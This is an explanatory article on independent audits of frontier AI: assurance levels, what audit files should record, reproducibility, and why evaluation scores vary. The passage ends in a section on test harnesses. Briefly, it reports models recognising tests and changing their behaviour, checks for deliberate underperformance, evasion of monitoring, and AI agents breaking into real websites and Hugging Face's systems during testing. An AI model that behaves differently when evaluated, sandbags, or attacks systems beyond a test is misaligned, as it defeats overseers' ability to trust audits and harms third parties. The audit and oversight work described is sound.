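# Reproducible and traceable audits of frontier AI: consistency, scale, flexibility and fairness

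## What is a frontier AI audit, and what is an assurance level?

A frontier AI audit is an independent check, against stated standards, of a leading AI developer's claims about the safety and security of its systems and the practices behind those claims. The auditor sees non-public information, such as internal test results, records of decisions and sometimes the inner workings of a model. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

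The idea of a frontier AI audit comes largely from financial auditing. Shareholders cannot go through a firm's ledgers, so an outside accountant does it for them and publishes an opinion. AI developers also keep much of their information confidential, some of it for good reason, since the details of a safeguard can help someone break it. People who depend on the systems must therefore take the company's word or rely on someone who has checked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in the full sense they defined did not yet exist, though they counted a few recent reviews as early, limited examples. Interest has grown since then, partly because AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked real business and government websites, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports.

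### Claims, criteria and evidence

Suppose an audited company claims that it tests every new model's ability to break into computer systems and holds back any model that scores above a set limit. The auditor, an outside organisation with no stake in the answer, judges this claim against audit criteria, which are standards fixed beforehand. Here the criteria might be the company's published policy and a rule about how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities. The evidence could include test logs, a signed release checklist, an interview with the person who approved the release, and the auditor's own run of the test. The auditor puts all of this in the audit file, along with its judgements and the reasons for them.

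Criteria are the least developed part of a frontier AI audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, no set of criteria for frontier AI is both universally accepted and detailed enough to use, so auditors have to assemble one from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. Commitments alone are not enough, because a company can comply fully with an undemanding policy. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which gives auditors procedures for checking a set list of controls. But late in the year, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) still listed the lack of clear standards for an effective audit as one of the field's open problems.

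### How an audit differs from a test or a safety report

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. In the hacking example, the evaluation produces the score, and the auditor has to establish whether the score supports the company's claim, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and whether anybody acted on the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. An audit that relies only on evaluations has the same limitation.

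Red-teaming is less structured, with testers attacking the system however they like to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Brundage and colleagues regard it as essential for that purpose, and an auditor can use its findings as evidence. But if a red team finds no failures, this shows only that those testers couldn't find any in the time they had.

A company's own safety report, often called a system card, describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For an auditor, it is mainly a source of claims to check. Such reports often leave out details of their methods, and some refer to outside testers without naming them. Companies may also have internal auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how internal auditors could give a developer's management sustained oversight of catastrophic risks. Internal auditors can have some independence from product teams, but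 Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders.

Most outside work has so far stayed close to evaluation. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that third parties have mainly tested models through external interfaces before release, and argues for giving outside assessors access much like an employee's.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

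An assurance level is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion is meant to support, given the auditor's access, time and methods, since no audit can give certainty. Established auditing has two main levels. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the company's statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers more evidence and concludes that the statement is right in all material respects. A yearly audit of accounts gives reasonable assurance. Accountants usually call limited assurance work a review.

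The two grades also apply outside accounting, under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the AI audit firm BABL AI, recommends the standard as a base for AI work. The firm concedes that it is an imperfect match and needs more content before auditors can apply it to AI.

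Brundage and colleagues adopted the two grades and added two more above them, making four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", and the paper's glossary equates AAL-2 with "reasonable assurance", though this second match is loose. Under international auditing standards, reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor is expected to look for material misstatements due to fraud as well as error. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so readers who take "reasonable assurance" in the accounting sense will expect too much of an AAL-2 report.

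### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels depend heavily on how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A safety case, which appears from AAL-2 upwards, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The table condenses the January 2026 proposal, and its example conclusions are paraphrases.

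| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a small number of months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| **Access (cumulative)** | Black-box access to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning and raw output scores; company statements and some internal documents | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety cases; past incidents; interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; full access for several independently chosen teams |
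| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Repeating a sample of the company's evaluations; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance; comparison of policy with actual decisions | Continuous automated monitoring; research on model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Verification of hardware; cryptographic records of origin; unannounced inspections; attacks on the verification tools themselves |
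| **Can detect** | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentation | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
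| **Example conclusion** | In three weeks of testing, no evidence emerged that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule for this deployment | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records show no hidden run above an agreed size | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
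| **Readiness, January 2026 estimate** | Achievable; early pilots complete | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if significant investment begins soon | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the conclusion resembles the accountant's negative form. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 address the possibility that the company is lying. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the stakes are very high and even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy a very sceptical party. Brundage and colleagues took its standard from the verification of arms control treaties, with possible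 agreements between the United States and China in mind.

The audit also widens from one system at AAL-1 towards the whole company. This guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor's conclusion is correct for the part examined but wrong for the company as a whole. For example, a company may control its flagship product well while running a riskier model internally. It may also secure its public interface but not the servers that store the model's weights, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

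All of this is a proposal. The paper has 48 authors, and it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models or sell related assurance, so they know the work well and stand to gain from more of it. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its guesses at the cost range from several hundred thousand dollars for an AAL-1 audit to several million a year at the highest level. It counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

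The paper appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The institute's founder said it was not mainly trying to become an auditor, though it had pilot audits planned. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an action-oriented think tank. Since then, it appears that nobody has revised the levels and no regulator has adopted them. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still cited the original scale, which runs from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4. Jefferson Public Radio reported that, in the same month, a group of experts in California had yet to advise the governor on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. Brundage and colleagues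 call the levels preliminary sketches and want a future oversight body to specify them more rigorously.

Real engagements can be hard to place on the scale. After agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. An AAL-1 audit lasts longer, a few weeks, and the auditor can at least query the system. The researchers were also investigating one event rather than checking a company's claims against criteria. A reader would learn none of this from a phrase such as "independent review".

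### From scoping to monitoring

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to follow the same broad steps, whatever tests the auditor chooses. The first step is scoping, in which the auditor and company agree in a contract which risks and systems the audit will cover, what it will leave out, and who is responsible for what. For the hacking claim, they have to decide whether the audit covers only models on sale or also those the company uses internally. The auditor also sets the criteria and the intended assurance level.

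Next, the company gives the auditor access to the agreed systems and records, often under restrictions, such as letting auditors read sensitive files only on its premises. During evidence gathering, the auditor runs tests, reads documents and interviews staff, and may widen the scope if something unexpected turns up. In the analysis stage, the auditor compares the evidence with the criteria. The auditor also has to ask whether each test measured the ability in question and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring it out. For example, a low hacking score is weak evidence that a model can't hack if the testers gave it poor tools.

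Verification means confirming particular facts, such as that the tested model matches the deployed one, or that the company ran an internal test as it described. Before the auditor finalises the conclusions, the company can correct factual errors and supply missing context. The report then gives the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board and senior executives receive the full text, and outsiders may get only a summary.

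Monitoring follows because AI systems change within days or weeks. Each finding should state its validity conditions, which are the facts that must remain true for the finding to hold, such as which model version is in use. If the company gives the model a new tool for running code, last month's hacking score may no longer describe the product, and the auditor has to withdraw or review the finding.

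### Four ways to check the checker

Four similar words describe different ways in which somebody might test an audit's reliability. The hacking claim can illustrate all of them.

Repeatability is the degree to which the same test gives the same result under the same conditions. If a model solves 14 of 40 hacking exercises on Monday and 21 on Tuesday, with nothing changed, the test has poor repeatability.

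Reproducibility means that another auditor with the same access could follow the recorded process and verify the results. An audit file makes this possible if it includes the model version, the exact prompts, the tools and the scoring rule for those 40 exercises, but not if it includes only a statement like "we tested hacking ability".

In re-performance, a second auditor takes the first auditor's file, obtains access and runs the exercises again. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could inspect auditors this way.

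An audit is traceable if a reader can follow each conclusion back to its evidence. For example, an inspector should be able to trace the sentence "the company followed its release rule" to the signed checklist, the test score and the notes from the interview with the manager who approved the release.

An audit can have one of these properties and lack another. An interview may be traceable, yet a second interviewer might hear something different. A well-documented test may have a reproducible process but still give scores that vary between runs, because language models often answer the same prompt differently.

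### Four demands that conflict

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit process should be consistent, so that readers can compare results across companies, and scalable, so that it can handle more audits and more complex systems. It should also be flexible in method, because the technology keeps changing, and fair to the audited company without losing independence.

Consistency conflicts with flexibility. Results are easiest to compare when every auditor uses the same method, but a fixed method goes out of date. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that systems are evolving faster than the ways of evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly rigid standards turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion and auditors cut corners. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation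 Framework* (2026), the US standards agency NIST leaned towards flexibility in a 2026 draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. If two organisations each build their own test, their results may not be comparable.

Scalability conflicts with consistency because wider coverage means more can vary. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a system, and then to testing several agents together, adds sources of variance to the final result. Scalability also conflicts with flexibility because automation, which makes large numbers of audits affordable, works best on procedures that stay the same.

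Fairness conflicts with independence because a company needs a chance to correct an auditor's mistakes, but can use that chance to press for a more favorable verdict. Allowing corrections also takes time, and a finding may be out of date within weeks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

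## What must an audit record so that another auditor can retrace it?

Nobody can check an audit afterwards if its records are missing or vague. Suppose, for example, that a company claims its deployed system, with safeguards on, completes fewer than 5% of a private set of 400 prohibited tasks. Each task is a request that the company's own policy forbids. The company keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in the training data of future models.

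An auditor runs every task once. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and records its output, crashes on 20 tasks, which the auditor leaves out. The system completes 15 of the remaining 380 (3.9%), and the auditor reports that the claim holds.

### From claim to conclusion

To make a finding traceable, an auditor must record the claim, the criterion, the procedure, the raw evidence, the judgement and the conclusion. If any of these is missing, the part of the audit that a second auditor cannot retrace depends on which one it is.

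An audit must record the company's claim word for word. "Deployed" and "with safeguards on" specify which system to test, and "fewer than 5%" sets the limit. If the audit records only a paraphrase, such as "the safeguards are effective", a second auditor can't tell whether a result of 3.9% supports the claim.

An auditor needs a criterion to apply the claim, and here it has to define "completes". Suppose that in six more transcripts the system gave most of the steps and then stopped, and the auditor did not count them. Counting them would give 21 out of 380, or 5.5%, and the claim would fail. Without a written criterion, nobody can tell whether the auditor followed a rule or chose the reading that suited the company.

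An audit must record its procedure, which is what the auditor actually did, including which tools the model had and how many attempts it got. Without this record, a second auditor can't tell whether a low score came from the safeguards or from a broken web browser in the harness.

The raw evidence is mainly the transcripts. A second auditor who has the procedure but no transcripts can rerun the test but can't check the first run. If the new run gives 6%, the difference from the first result could come from a grading mistake, a change to the system or ordinary variation between runs.

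Judgement covers the decisions that no rule settled, such as excluding the 20 crashed tasks. Excluding them is reasonable if the crashes were random, but not if the harness crashed mostly on long tasks where the model was making progress. If the system would have completed five of those 20, the total would be 20 out of 400, which is exactly 5% rather than "fewer than" 5%. The file should include the reason for the exclusion as well as the number of tasks excluded.

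Finally, the conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. Another auditor can trace "The system completed 3.9% of 380 tasks under these conditions" back to the evidence, but not "The system refuses nearly all dangerous requests", because real users write their own requests.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made their judgements traceable in much this way in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria but did not test models. They gave a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements, so a reader who disputes a score can find the sentence it was based on. Their task was easier than an auditor's in one respect, because the policies are public and much of an auditor's evidence is confidential.

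### The experienced-auditor test

Financial auditors have long had rules about what to record. In the United States, the main one is *AS 1215*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Under the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, the file must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. That auditor must also be able to determine who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

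The PCAOB took the idea for its first draft from the rules for US government audits, according to its background notes. The international standard, ISA 230, has nearly the same test. The British edition, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025), also requires that the outsider be able to understand the significant professional judgements behind the conclusions.

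The test prevents auditors from relying on memory to fill gaps in the record. Neither standard accepts an oral explanation alone as support for the work, although an auditor may use one to clarify the written record. The FRC warns that notes written after the work are likely to be less accurate than notes written during it.

The PCAOB's rule also requires auditors to keep information on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusions, along with records of what they did about it. They must document disagreements about significant matters, and a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should record that. The auditors have 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the file, and must then keep it for seven years. After the 14 days they may add material but not delete any, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

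In the 5% case, the six half-finished transcripts are contradictory information of this kind. If a team member wanted to count them, the file should contain her objection and the lead auditor's reason for overruling it, which is where a second auditor would probably start.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Even a complete file can contain weak evidence. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* and the international ISA 500, which Ireland has adopted as IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023), Audit Evidence* (2023), both require evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness measures its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence where the risk of error is higher, and may need less where the evidence is better. But according to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

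If the auditor had tested last month's version of the model by mistake, running 4,000 tasks instead of 400 would only give a more precise figure for the wrong system. That evidence would be plentiful but not appropriate. Ten well-graded tasks on the right system would be appropriate evidence but too little, because each task would account for ten percentage points of the result.

Under AS 1105, evidence is also generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, or if the auditor obtains it directly rather than indirectly. The auditor's own run of the 400 tasks is therefore better evidence than a company spreadsheet of results. An auditor who uses the spreadsheet has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. In an AI evaluation, this could mean checking the spreadsheet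 against the raw logs and looking for logged runs that are missing from the spreadsheet.

Under AS 1105, questioning staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works, so an engineer's assurance that the safeguards are always on needs support from other evidence, such as configuration records. A refusal to provide information can also be evidence. IAASA's text gives the example of managers who refuse to provide a statement that the auditor has requested. If the company won't release the logs of the 20 crashed runs, the auditor should record the refusal and take it into account.

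Under AS 1105, observing a procedure gives limited evidence, partly because people may carry it out differently when an auditor is watching. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI models also now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that recognised the 400 tasks as a test might refuse more of them than it would in real use.

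AS 1105 also bars auditors from projecting results from specially chosen items onto everything else. The company's staff chose which 400 tasks to write, so the 3.9% describes only those tasks, not prohibited requests in general.

### What the audit file should contain

Applied to the 5% claim, these rules lead to a fairly long list. The details in the table are invented, like the case itself.

| Item | What the file contains | What a second auditor can then check |
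|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | Exact build, dates of the test, evidence that customers had the same build on those dates | Whether the auditor tested the system in the claim |
| **Safeguard versions** | Each filter, its version and settings, and whether it was on | Whether the test had the same protections as the product |
| **System prompt** | Full text of the standing instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation | Whether the test used stricter instructions than the product does |
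| **Harness** | Code, tools, and limits on time and steps | Whether the model had a fair chance of completing the tasks |
| **Tasks** | All 400, with their authors and sources | Whether the tasks are realistic, varied and really prohibited |
| **Settings** | Degree of randomness, maximum length of output, one attempt per task | Whether a new run matches the old conditions |
| **Transcripts** | Every input, tool use and output, including those from crashed runs | Whether the system did what the graders recorded |
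| **Grading rules** | Definition of "completes", instructions to graders, how often graders disagreed | Whether another grader would count the same 15 |
| **Exclusions** | The 20 crashed tasks, the reason, who decided, and whether that person had seen the score | Whether the exclusions could have changed the result |
| **Changes** | Time limit raised from 10 to 30 minutes after the first 100 tasks; those 100 run again | Whether all the results come from the same test |
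| **Dissent** | The objection about the six half-finished transcripts, and the reply | Which judgement is most open to challenge |

Auditors can easily neglect to record changes to their method, because most changes are improvements. A longer time limit, for example, may correct a fault in the test, but an auditor who has seen the early scores can also use such a change to steer the result. This is one reason to fix parts of the method in advance. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in company safety policies. Some commitments had weakened between versions, and without change logs, outsiders couldn't easily tell legitimate adaptation from lowered standards.

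The table covers only one test, and most audits also draw on interviews and internal documents. For interviews with staff, the FRC suggests recording the date and each person's name and job title. A second auditor can then interview the same people.

### Which accounting rules carry over to AI

The rules about contrary evidence, dissent and dated additions need almost no adaptation for AI audits. The experienced-auditor test also carries over, but someone has to decide who counts as experienced. The PCAOB means a person who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. AI auditing has no settled qualification, and a file that is clear to a machine-learning engineer may confuse a specialist in corporate governance. An auditor of a frontier developer probably has to write for both.

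The accounting test is also weaker than reproducibility, because the outsider must be able to understand the work but doesn't have to be able to repeat it. This matters less in accounting, where the invoices and bank records usually still exist after the audit and a short reference is enough to find them. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor starts with invoice number 452 and selects every 40th invoice after that, so anyone with the sales journal can find the same invoices.

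A short reference like that works for an AI company's stored documents, but not for a test. The test creates its own evidence, and by the next day the same prompt may produce a different answer or the company may have replaced the model. Under ISA 500, auditors may have to ask the company to keep electronic information that disappears after a time, or do their work while it is still available. An AI auditor needs to do both, by saving the full transcripts and getting the company to preserve the tested versions of the model and its safeguards.

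The FRC's standard allows financial auditors to throw away superseded working papers and notes of preliminary thinking, but early attempts at an AI evaluation can be evidence. If the auditor tried five harnesses and reported only the one that gave 3.9%, the other four results are also evidence of what the system can do.

The seven-year retention rule is also harder to apply to AI audits. A stolen accounting file can embarrass a company and move its share price, but stolen transcripts of completed prohibited tasks might contain working malware. An AI auditor has to keep this material long enough for someone to check it and secure it the whole time, and the accounting standards give little guidance on this.

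The IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, proposed revisions to ISA 500 and two related standards in August. The revisions include a new definition of audit evidence for what *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* calls "today's digital environment". The consultation runs until 15 December 2026, according to *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, so anyone who adapts ISA 500 for AI is working from a text under revision.

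### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

Few people will see an audit file, so most outsiders depend on what the company or the evaluator publishes. Several groups have tried to set a minimum for this disclosure.

The most specific attempt is a checklist called STREAM ("a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, designed it for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers what an evaluation tests, how the developer ran it, and how the results affected decisions. The first version applies only to benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) about chemical and biological dangers. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, the team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

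STREAM is a standard for reports, so a developer could meet it even after running a poor test. It also requires less than an audit file would contain. For the 5% claim, a report modelled on STREAM would describe the tasks, the grading and the test conditions. A second auditor would still need the 400 tasks and all the transcripts.

Other guidance shares three of its designers' concerns: purpose, method and use. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state the intent of an evaluation and the context it should inform, and to document metrics, datasets and protocols. In 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed its first joint guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that this guidance covers the settings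 under which a model produces its answers, the scoring criteria and the logs evaluators should keep.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) uses STREAM to compare what developers include in their reports and what they leave out. It covers three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because their documentation was among the most detailed available. Reed and colleagues argue that more detailed reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the methods. The comparison can't show how the industry performs as a whole, because it covers only three reports, all chosen for their detail, and only chemical and biological tests.

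Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers' openness each year. The average score was 40 out of 100, and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test material overlapped with its training data. In the paper's own survey of typical gaps, developers withhold the prompts and the instructions to graders. They almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the chosen danger threshold with their red-teaming summaries.

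Even a relatively open company leaves much out. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a public technical report, an updated risk assessment and two independent evaluations. But Vishwarupe and colleagues found that key sections of the risk report remained redacted and that outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

### The case for requiring reproducibility at NeurIPS

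In May 2026, Vishwarupe and fellow computer scientists at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, require reproducible evidence for safety claims about frontier models. They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers have to disclose more when a claim matters more, but that the reverse is often true for frontier safety. A claim that a model is safe to release may come with only a single percentage, even though a paper about image recognition may include code and data.

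The proposal mainly covers claims that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. A description such as "The system completed 3.9% of these tasks" falls under the proposal once someone uses it to argue for releasing the system. The proposal would also cover any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, regardless of the paper's conclusions.

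Authors would have to list every such claim and the material needed to check it. They would also state which version of the system they tested, in what environment, with which components switched on, and what remains uncertain. How much they could then conclude would depend on how much they disclosed:

- **Public:** Anyone can obtain the prompts, code, grading rules and model version and run the test again. The claim gets full weight.
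- **Controlled:** Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or an approved auditor examines the material and the public gets a summary. The claim gets strong but qualified weight.
- **Restricted:** Not even confidential review is possible. The authors may mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

If reproducibility means that anybody can rerun a test, a strict requirement would either spread dangerous material or keep the most serious work out of the conference. The most important tests are also the most hazardous to publish. A set of prompts that reliably draws out instructions for a biological weapon is itself dangerous. The 400 prohibited tasks would also be much less useful as a test if developers could train on them, and some harnesses contain trade secrets.

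Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that reproduction requires a qualified, independent second party who can see what the first one saw, but doesn't require publication. Medical ethics boards already review patient data they never release, and specialists examine software flaws before the public hears of them. For proprietary but harmless material, a single reviewer could replace the full panel of five to seven.

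This answers the objection in principle, but their worked example shows that much depends on what the second party does. An imaginary developer claims that its model falls below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A panel receives the prompts, the grading instructions, the score for each prompt and instructions for accessing the model. It finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with three caveats. The model had no agent tools, nobody tested whether it recognised that it was being evaluated, and the AI model that graded the answers disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample.

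Disagreement on that scale would be serious in the 5% case, because 8% of 380 transcripts is about 30, twice the number the auditor counted as completed. Nothing in the example shows that the panel ran the prompts itself, either. A panel that only reads the material can find a weak argument or a missing control, but it can't tell whether a fresh run would give the same score. To check that, the second party needs the same access to the running system as the first auditor, with the same safeguards and settings, as well as the paperwork.

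The confidential panel would also start small, with at most five papers per conference and 40 to 60 hours of work on each. Companies can also publish safety claims in their own reports, where NeurIPS's rules don't apply. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that developers value the legitimacy of peer review, which is probably true of research papers. But a company making the 5% claim would most likely put it in a system card, so auditors and regulators would have to adopt the same rule for it to have much effect there.

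### What the public has to take on trust

Other proposals also divide information by audience. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would make a study's high-level findings and limitations public. In-depth methods and detailed analysis would go only to trusted networks, while private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses would stay private. According to AISI, the Canadian institute also wants as much openness as possible but would withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks. Under either approach, most of what a second auditor needs would not be public.

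In the 5% case, the public might learn the score, the number of tasks, the test conditions and the second auditor's name. It would have to trust that the tasks were hard enough for the score to be meaningful, that the redactions hide dangerous details rather than embarrassing ones, and that the second auditor was competent, independent and saw the same file as the first. Tamper-evident logs can help show that the files match. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether somebody has softened or withheld a negative finding.

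Evaluators can reduce the trust required by publishing their own reports. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has issued public reports separately from the developers, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Readers then have an account that the developer did not write, although they still can't see the test material. If the company in the example refused to show its 400 tasks even to a second auditor, under Vishwarupe and colleagues' rule it could still mention the 3.9%, but not as a reason to release the system.

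## Why can the same test give different results?

Suppose a second auditor obtains the whole audit file for the 5% claim and reruns the company's prohibited tasks. In the first run the system completed 15 of 380, or 3.9%. In the second it might complete 11 or 19, even with the same model, prompts and tools. Chance can explain differences of that size, and an auditor can estimate its effect and reduce it by collecting more data. Other differences come from decisions about how to run and score the test. More data doesn't reduce these differences, and in two cases from 2026 such decisions changed the result much more than chance did.

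### Random sampling of outputs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. One different token near the start can lead to a different plan, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps has many chances to diverge from an earlier run.

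Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Researchers at the university tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs for each task. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally.

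How much a score varies between runs depends on whether the system completes the same tasks each time. Suppose a system completes 6 of 200 prohibited tasks, or 3%. If it always completes those six and no others, every run will give 3%. If instead every task has a 3% chance of success, the score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or about 1.2 percentage points. An auditor who runs each task only once can't tell these two cases apart.

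NIST found both patterns in real data. Its *New Report*, which summarises the agency's statistical guide NIST AI 800-3, describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, so the logic results contained more randomness even though the averages were about the same.

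### Numerical nondeterminism

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should prevent this because the software always picks the most probable token. One cause is the way providers batch requests, according to *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government AI institutes.

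Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different total. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide which one ranks first, and two answers to the same prompt diverge from that point.

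The guidance gives no figure for this effect. An auditor can measure it on the system being audited by sending the same prompts many times at temperature zero, during both busy and quiet hours. Differences between providers may be larger. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities because one stores the model's numbers less precisely or limits how much text the model can take in.

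### Prompt wording

The Princeton researchers found that agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

An older experiment shows how much a prompt can affect a score. In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The British team gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, told the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7. The British and American teams put their margins of error at 0.4 and 0.3 points, so the gap of more than 9 points was not due to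 chance.

### The harness

A harness determines what information a model receives and what it keeps between steps. This matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the games, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

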